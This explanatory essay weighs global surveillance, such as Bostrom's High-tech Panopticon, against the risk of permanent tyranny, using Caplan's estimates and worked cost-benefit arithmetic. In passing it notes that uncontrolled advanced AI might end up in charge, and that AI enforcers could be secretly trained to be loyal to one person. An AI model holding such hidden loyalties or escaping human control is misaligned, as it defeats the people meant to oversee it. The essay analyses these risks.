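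No one could test in advance whether a regime was safe enough to last. To be 95 per cent confident that its yearly risk of collapse was below 0.00007 per cent, researchers would need about 4.3 million years of experience without a collapse, such as 100 identical regimes that each lasted 43,000 years. Anyone arguing that a regime could be permanent therefore has to list the dangers to it and show how to remove each one. A danger missing from the list could end the regime, and Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete.

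Even so, a tyranny that lasted 5,000 years before failing unexpectedly would be only slightly less terrible for the people who lived under it. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord classifies such regimes by whether humanity can still achieve a good future afterwards. If it can, he calls the period a dark age. If the regime leaves humanity much more likely to die out than to recover, he counts it as an existential catastrophe, however long it lasts.

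The plan also depends on advanced AI working as its owners intend. If an AI system could not reliably follow a dictator's goals, he might hesitate to give it an army. But Finnveden and colleagues think that if people kept building more capable AI without learning to control it, the likely result would be AI systems in charge instead of a return to ordinary politics.

Another reply to the doubters is that permanent authoritarian rule has to be established only once. Karnofsky observes that a society that opposes lock-in can change its mind at any time, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to establish it permanently. Even a small yearly chance of this adds up to a large one over a long enough period.

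### Making free institutions permanent

The same reasoning applies to free societies if they can become permanent too. Suppose that each century brings a 2 per cent chance of people making free institutions permanent and a 1 per cent chance of a permanent tyranny taking over. One of these will happen eventually, and it will be tyranny in about a third of cases. The odds over the very long term depend on how likely each outcome is relative to the other, even if both are unlikely in any given century.

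Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all change except through a few processes that people have approved, such as voting and moral reflection. AI systems could stop a coup but obey an elected government that wanted to change the tax system or even the constitution. A society might need such protection, because otherwise each generation would face the same risk of losing its freedom for good.

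Karnofsky considers lock-in frightening by default but allows that permanent human rights protections could be good. Deciding what to make permanent is difficult, however. People in 1800 would probably have permanently protected slave ownership, and people today may be making mistakes they cannot see. Rules that voters can always change would avoid locking in such mistakes, but voters could then end free elections. To prevent that, the founders would have to bar voters from abolishing free elections and trust AI systems to recognize a fair election.

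These systems would need some of a tyrant's powers. They would have to detect plots, command more force than any rebel, and ignore orders from a president who had decided to stay in office. Whoever trained them could secretly make them loyal to himself, and their resistance to change would then protect him. Building them gradually would reduce this danger. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could first aim to be stable for a few decades, then add protections as people became more confident about what they wanted. But a dictatorship could also entrench itself gradually, as in MacAskill's escape velocity, so outsiders might find it hard to tell from a cautious democracy in the early stages.

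### Published estimates

Caplan gives the best-known figure. He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more. He describes this as guesswork, and offers it because a number shows more clearly than a word like "serious" what somebody believes. He also says how his estimate would change under different assumptions:

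| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they wish | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

If the bottom two rows were the only possible outcomes, Caplan's overall estimate of 5 per cent would imply a chance of about 20 per cent that all countries merge into one within 1,000 years. Someone who thinks such a merger is much less likely, but otherwise agrees with Caplan, should put the overall risk well below 5 per cent.

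80,000 Hours gives no figure of its own but considers the risk much lower than Caplan does, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not last forever. Caplan's estimate is for a regime that lasts at least 1,000 years, so the two are partly assessing different risks.

Two other estimates are not forecasts of tyranny, though they are easily mistaken for them. Finnveden and colleagues give at least a 20 per cent probability that a society stable for trillions of years is feasible once AGI exists, and they are more confident that stability for millions of years is feasible. They do not estimate how likely anyone is to build such a society. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the long-term future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. His estimate includes changes for the better.

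No totalitarian state has ever ruled the world, so Caplan's figures are judgements, as is the estimate of about 1 per cent per century in the early draft of Rafferty's paper. Caplan's table still shows what he thinks matters most. His estimate is 250 times higher if the world has one country than if it has as many as now, but government control of genetic screening only doubles it. He gives no separate figure for better surveillance.

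## Weighing catastrophe against permanent tyranny

In a passage that Econlib (2008) reprints, Caplan asks people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity to consider that unification itself may be "the greater threat". Whether he is right depends on how likely each danger is, how bad it would be, and how much a monitoring system would change it. One way to combine these is to build the system only if:

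*p* × *s* × *C* > *t* × *T* + *L*

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe without the system, *s* is the share of that chance the system would remove, and *C* is the loss from the catastrophe. *t* is the chance of permanent tyranny that the system would add, and *T* is the loss from that tyranny. *L* is the ordinary harm to liberty, such as self-censorship and wrongful arrests, minus ordinary benefits such as a fall in crime.

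Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent and the system would cut it by 60 per cent, a gain of 3 percentage points. If the two losses are equal, the system may add up to 3 points of tyranny risk before we count the ordinary costs. If civilization would recover from the catastrophe, and the loss is only a tenth as bad as permanent tyranny, the limit is 0.3 points. The limit changes a great deal with the assumptions:

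| Chance of catastrophe | Share prevented | Limit on added tyranny risk if the losses are equal | Limit if the catastrophe is a tenth as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 12 points | 1.2 points |
| 5% | 60% | 3 points | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 20% | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| 1% | 60% | 0.6 points | 0.06 points |

The system's ordinary drawbacks lower every limit. If they are as bad as a 1-point chance of permanent tyranny, the limit in the second row falls from 3 points to 2. For the recoverable catastrophe, they would outweigh the whole benefit, so the system would not be worth building even if it carried no risk of tyranny.

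Cheaper measures also lower the limit. If DNA screening and vaccines would already halve the 5 per cent risk, the monitoring system can reduce only the remaining 2.5 per cent, and the limit is 1.5 percentage points if catastrophe and permanent tyranny are counted as equal losses.

Both probabilities also have to cover the same period. Caplan estimates that the risk of lasting totalitarianism over 1,000 years is almost 25 points higher if all countries merge into one than if their number does not fall. If the monitoring system cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 2 per cent per century, it would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 years from 40 to 18 per cent, a gain of 22 points rather than 3. If catastrophe and lasting totalitarianism were equally bad, a system that required a world government would then fail the test only narrowly.

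### Devastation is not extinction

The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns devastation, which could mean the death of 15 per cent of the world's people. Bostrom thinks that even people who are highly suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. This is plausible as long as they could later get their privacy back, but preventing such destruction is a weaker reason to risk a tyranny that nobody could ever end.

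Suppose that tyranny makes every life a tenth worse. With 8.2 billion people who each live 80 years, the harm equals the loss of about ten million lives a year. After about 120 years, it would equal the 1.2 billion deaths at Bostrom's threshold, and after 1,200 years it would be ten times as great. The catastrophe is therefore "a tenth as bad" as a tyranny that lasts about 1,200 years. If the tyranny lasted a million years, the limit on the added risk would fall from 3 points to about one chance in 285,000.

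Defenders of the system can reply that devastation might lead to something worse. If there is a one in ten chance that civilization would never recover, devastation is at least a tenth as bad as extinction. Survivors might also accept a dictator who promised to prevent another attack, so preventing the catastrophe would reduce the risk of tyranny.

Treating the losses as equal is more reasonable if the catastrophe is extinction. 80,000 Hours notes that Ord classes both extinction and inescapable tyranny as existential risks, but the losses need not be exactly equal. Someone who expects most lives under the regime to be worth living should consider extinction worse, while someone who expects constant terror may consider the regime worse.

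Tyranny could also cause devastation. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines rulers with AI police to suppress revolts and robots to do the work, who could kill much of their own population without losing power or wrecking the economy. He adds that the same technology would weaken their motive, since they would already be secure and rich. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall, even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. If so, the system fails the test whenever the losses are equal. Bostrom concedes that stronger surveillance could in theory make civilization more vulnerable, for example if it made leaders more prone to foolish decisions.

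### Choices that cannot be undone

The rule as written assumes that people must decide now. They might instead learn more first, and the option to decide later is itself valuable.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the world is vulnerable. If it is, a catastrophe is certain without the system, which would prevent it 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that building the system permanently adds 4 percentage points to the risk of tyranny, and that tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad. Building it today would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by 6 points on average, for a net gain of 2 points.

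Suppose that a government waits ten years, learns whether the world is vulnerable, and builds the system only if it is. In one case out of ten it gains 56 points, which averages 5.6. Waiting is almost three times as good as building now, because it avoids the risk of tyranny in the nine cases where the system isn't needed. It remains better unless the chance that a catastrophe in a vulnerable world comes before the system is ready exceeds about 64 per cent.

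An irreversible choice should therefore pass the test by more than a small margin. But extinction is irreversible too, and a government that waits may lose its chance to reconsider. The argument for waiting is strongest if humanity could recover from the catastrophe, since the survivors could still build the system. The argument also depends on learning in time whether the system is needed, so waiting has no option value if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself.

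The margin required also depends on how irreversible the system is. Britain could destroy its identity register because hardly anybody depended on it yet. A monitoring system that a country could dismantle as easily would need a smaller margin, at least in its first years.

Supporters and opponents of widespread surveillance often avoid this comparison by appealing to a precautionary principle, which says it is better to be safe than sorry. Sunstein (2016), in *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism*, observes that supporters use the principle to prevent deaths, while opponents use it to protect privacy and liberty. Each side then sees only some of the risks. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Managing risks the right way* calls the principle incoherent because precautions create risks of their own, so the principle forbids the same steps it requires.

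Vermeule's *Precautionary Constitutionalism* gives an early example. Robert Yates, who opposed the American Constitution under the name Brutus, held that the people should never authorize their rulers to do anything that would injure the people if done. His rule applies however unlikely the injury is, so it would forbid the freedom tag, but also most police forces and armies.

### Waiting for clear evidence

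Bostrom doubts governments would have time to act once a real weapon comes into view, although people who want to wait expect them to. He imagines that a leading laboratory published a paper last week and a blogger is now explaining how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments might have only hours or days to respond, but a system like the High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build, plus the time needed to win political support.

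He also doubts that clear evidence would produce agreement. During the Cold War, all sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible. Getting rid of most of the weapons would have reduced the danger and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Governments did better with the ozone layer, which they protected through the Montreal Protocol, but they didn't reach that agreement until 1987, 13 years after scientists first warned about the chemicals responsible.

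The danger could also grow quickly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens. If one person in a million is willing to cause mass destruction, and experts are as likely to be willing as anyone else, the expected number of willing experts is 0.03. If AI gave 30 million people the same ability, the expected number would be 30. Evidence that the risk was small a few years ago might then be a poor guide to the risk today.

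A system that arrives too early, however, may be the wrong one. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes this problem in AI regulation. In 2023 and 2024 the exact form of the risks was unclear, and he saw a high risk that early laws would impose pointless requirements and miss the worst dangers. His company therefore supported measures that kept options open and prepared for a faster response later, such as laws requiring AI developers to disclose their safety tests. He now considers the risks clear enough for mandatory testing. The makers of a freedom tag would face a similar problem, because they would not know which weapon its software had to recognize. But Bostrom's blogger scenario would not leave them several years for evidence to accumulate, as Amodei had.

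### Building a system and leaving it in standby

Bostrom's compromise is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. The choices then compare as follows:

| Approach | No easy weapon appears | A weapon appears with years of warning | A weapon appears with days of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | No added risk of tyranny | Time to design for the actual weapon | Too late |
| Prepare designs and laws only | Little added risk | A faster start | Probably too late |
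| Build and hold in standby | Added risk for nothing | Ready to adapt | Ready, if it works at once |
| Build and run now | Added risk and lost privacy for nothing | Already running | Protected, if the software recognizes the weapon |

Standby's main advantage over waiting is in the last column, so the case for it depends on how likely a very short warning is. Nobody has a good estimate of that. The case also depends on how much the standby system would increase the risk of tyranny in the years when nothing happened.

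A system that nobody uses may also fail when it is needed. Bostrom says no one can make such a system fully reliable overnight. People would need to have their tags already, officers would need practice, and developers would need recordings of ordinary life to measure how often the software raised false alarms. A standby system would probably have to monitor some people some of the time, and citizens could not easily tell when it was off.

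Quick activation conflicts with the safeguards against misuse, as do quick changes to the list of forbidden acts. For example, a minister who can start full monitoring alone could do so the night before an election.

### Would a calm project prevent a worse one?

Bostrom's most interesting reply to the fear of tyranny is that a well-intentioned project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by keeping a government from throwing together a more dangerous project during a crisis.

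Decisions made in a crisis may be worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) quotes Robert F. Kennedy on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He believed that if the American government had had to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The crisis lasted 13 days, which gave the government time to find a less dangerous response than an air strike. After a city was destroyed, a government might have less time and face a much angrier public.

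To put numbers on the reply, suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of a crisis that would lead to a hastily built system, and that such a system has a 10 per cent chance of producing permanent tyranny. Without a calm project, the overall risk of permanent tyranny is 4 per cent. If the calm project carries a 3 per cent risk and reliably replaces the hasty one, it lowers the overall risk by one percentage point.

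But a crisis would also affect the calm project. Frightened legislators might remove its safeguards, and the cameras would already be in place. If a crisis added 3 percentage points to the project's risk, its total risk would be 3 + 0.4 × 3, or 4.2 per cent, slightly worse than having no project. The reply is sound in principle, but small differences in numbers that nobody has measured can change the answer.

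It also does not favour surveillance in particular. A calm government could instead write limits on emergency powers, or stockpile vaccines and respirators to make panic after an attack less likely. These preparations might prevent a badly designed surveillance system without the government having to build any.

### The danger of overcorrection

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about both the misuse of AI and the response to it. They warn that if governments answer the threat of terrorism with intense surveillance and keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority, this "could easily become an overcorrection" and prepare the way for a totalitarian regime that AI would then help to lock in. Amodei makes the same point about biological terrorism in *The Adolescence of Technology*. An attack could kill millions, but overreacting to the risk could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

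Bostrom and Hendrycks agree that a frightened government is dangerous. Bostrom's reply suggests building a safer system before governments become frightened, while Hendrycks and colleagues recommend narrower measures, including restricted access to the most dangerous AI models, early detection of disease, and legal liability for AI developers. In their ideal outcome, authorities use monitoring only "at the minimum level necessary to make risks negligible" and cannot use it to suppress dissent. That minimum might be modest for a biological weapon that needs special equipment, but making the risk negligible for a bomb made from glass, metal and batteries could require almost everything the freedom tag does.

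Caplan would be more sceptical of any large project. He concludes from the history of totalitarianism that "moderation and inaction are underrated". In his example, countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century frequently became rich through gradual growth, while countries that waged total war on it often choked off growth and starved. The comparison is a useful warning against panic. But an engineered pandemic, unlike poverty, might suddenly become irreversible because a government waited another year.

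### Rights and consent

Some critics reject the inequality regardless of the numbers used, because it assumes that enough safety can outweigh any loss of liberty. They think some ways of treating innocent people are wrong whatever the total benefit. The same arithmetic could be used to justify jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. The philosopher Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints", or limits on how anyone may pursue a goal, but he left open whether they still hold when respecting them would lead to moral catastrophe.

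Many people who believe in rights think that rights can be overridden when enough is at stake. The inequality then applies again, but with a higher standard. For instance, a government might have to show that the benefit is many times the harm, and that no less intrusive measure would work. The victims of an attack have rights too, although a state that fails to prevent their murder does not wrong them in the same way as a state that murders them.

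Huemer (2020), a libertarian philosopher, shows in *The Case for Tyranny* how hard the problem can be for a defender of liberty. He does not support censorship or concentration camps, but he expects technology eventually to let a single person destroy everyone, and he doubts that people would foresee every threat they needed to ban or invent defenses against. He suggests that everyone may need close monitoring, especially government officials. He left the last item on his list of solutions blank for readers to fill in. One replied that the state has historically been the best tool for a small group to ruin whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but said this did not solve the problem of dangerous individuals.

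A separate objection is that even if a majority votes for universal monitoring, the minority must wear the tags without having consented. In an ordinary country, people who object strongly can at least try to leave. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* points out that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it. The global governance that Bostrom pairs with surveillance would also override national votes.

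But a country that refused would expose foreigners to a danger they never accepted, so consent cannot settle the dispute among people alive today. Consent counts more clearly against a permanent system, because future generations would live under a decision they had no part in and could not reverse. A vote to renew the system every ten years would help only if a country that voted no could still dismantle it.

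### Very small probabilities

Such calculations are easiest to abuse when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. Huemer supposes that humanity could last another million years, with about 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives, which could seem to justify almost any precaution.

Caplan applies the same probability to people alive now. A one-in-a-million risk to each of seven billion people amounts to 7,000 expected deaths, or $70 billion at $10 million a life. He considers this worth some research, but says no sensible person loses sleep over such a risk. Huemer's total is about 14,000 times as large because he counts people who have not been born.

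A comment under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* reads the High-tech Panopticon mostly as an illustration of what such massive expected values might justify. Bostrom's threshold does not depend on those values, because the death of 15 per cent of the people now alive would be terrible regardless of how many people lived later.

Counting future people also makes permanent tyranny worse. If it is as bad as extinction, then on Huemer's assumptions a system that adds a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected loss of 100 million lives. The system would be worth building if it lowered the chance of extinction by two in a million and raised the chance of tyranny by one in a million, and a disaster if those numbers were swapped. Nobody can tell these cases apart, and the chance that an argument for such a small probability contains a mistake is larger than the probability itself.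 This objection is much weaker if the chance of catastrophe is several per cent, but someone would have to show that it is, and Bostrom's paper gives no probability for the hypothesis.
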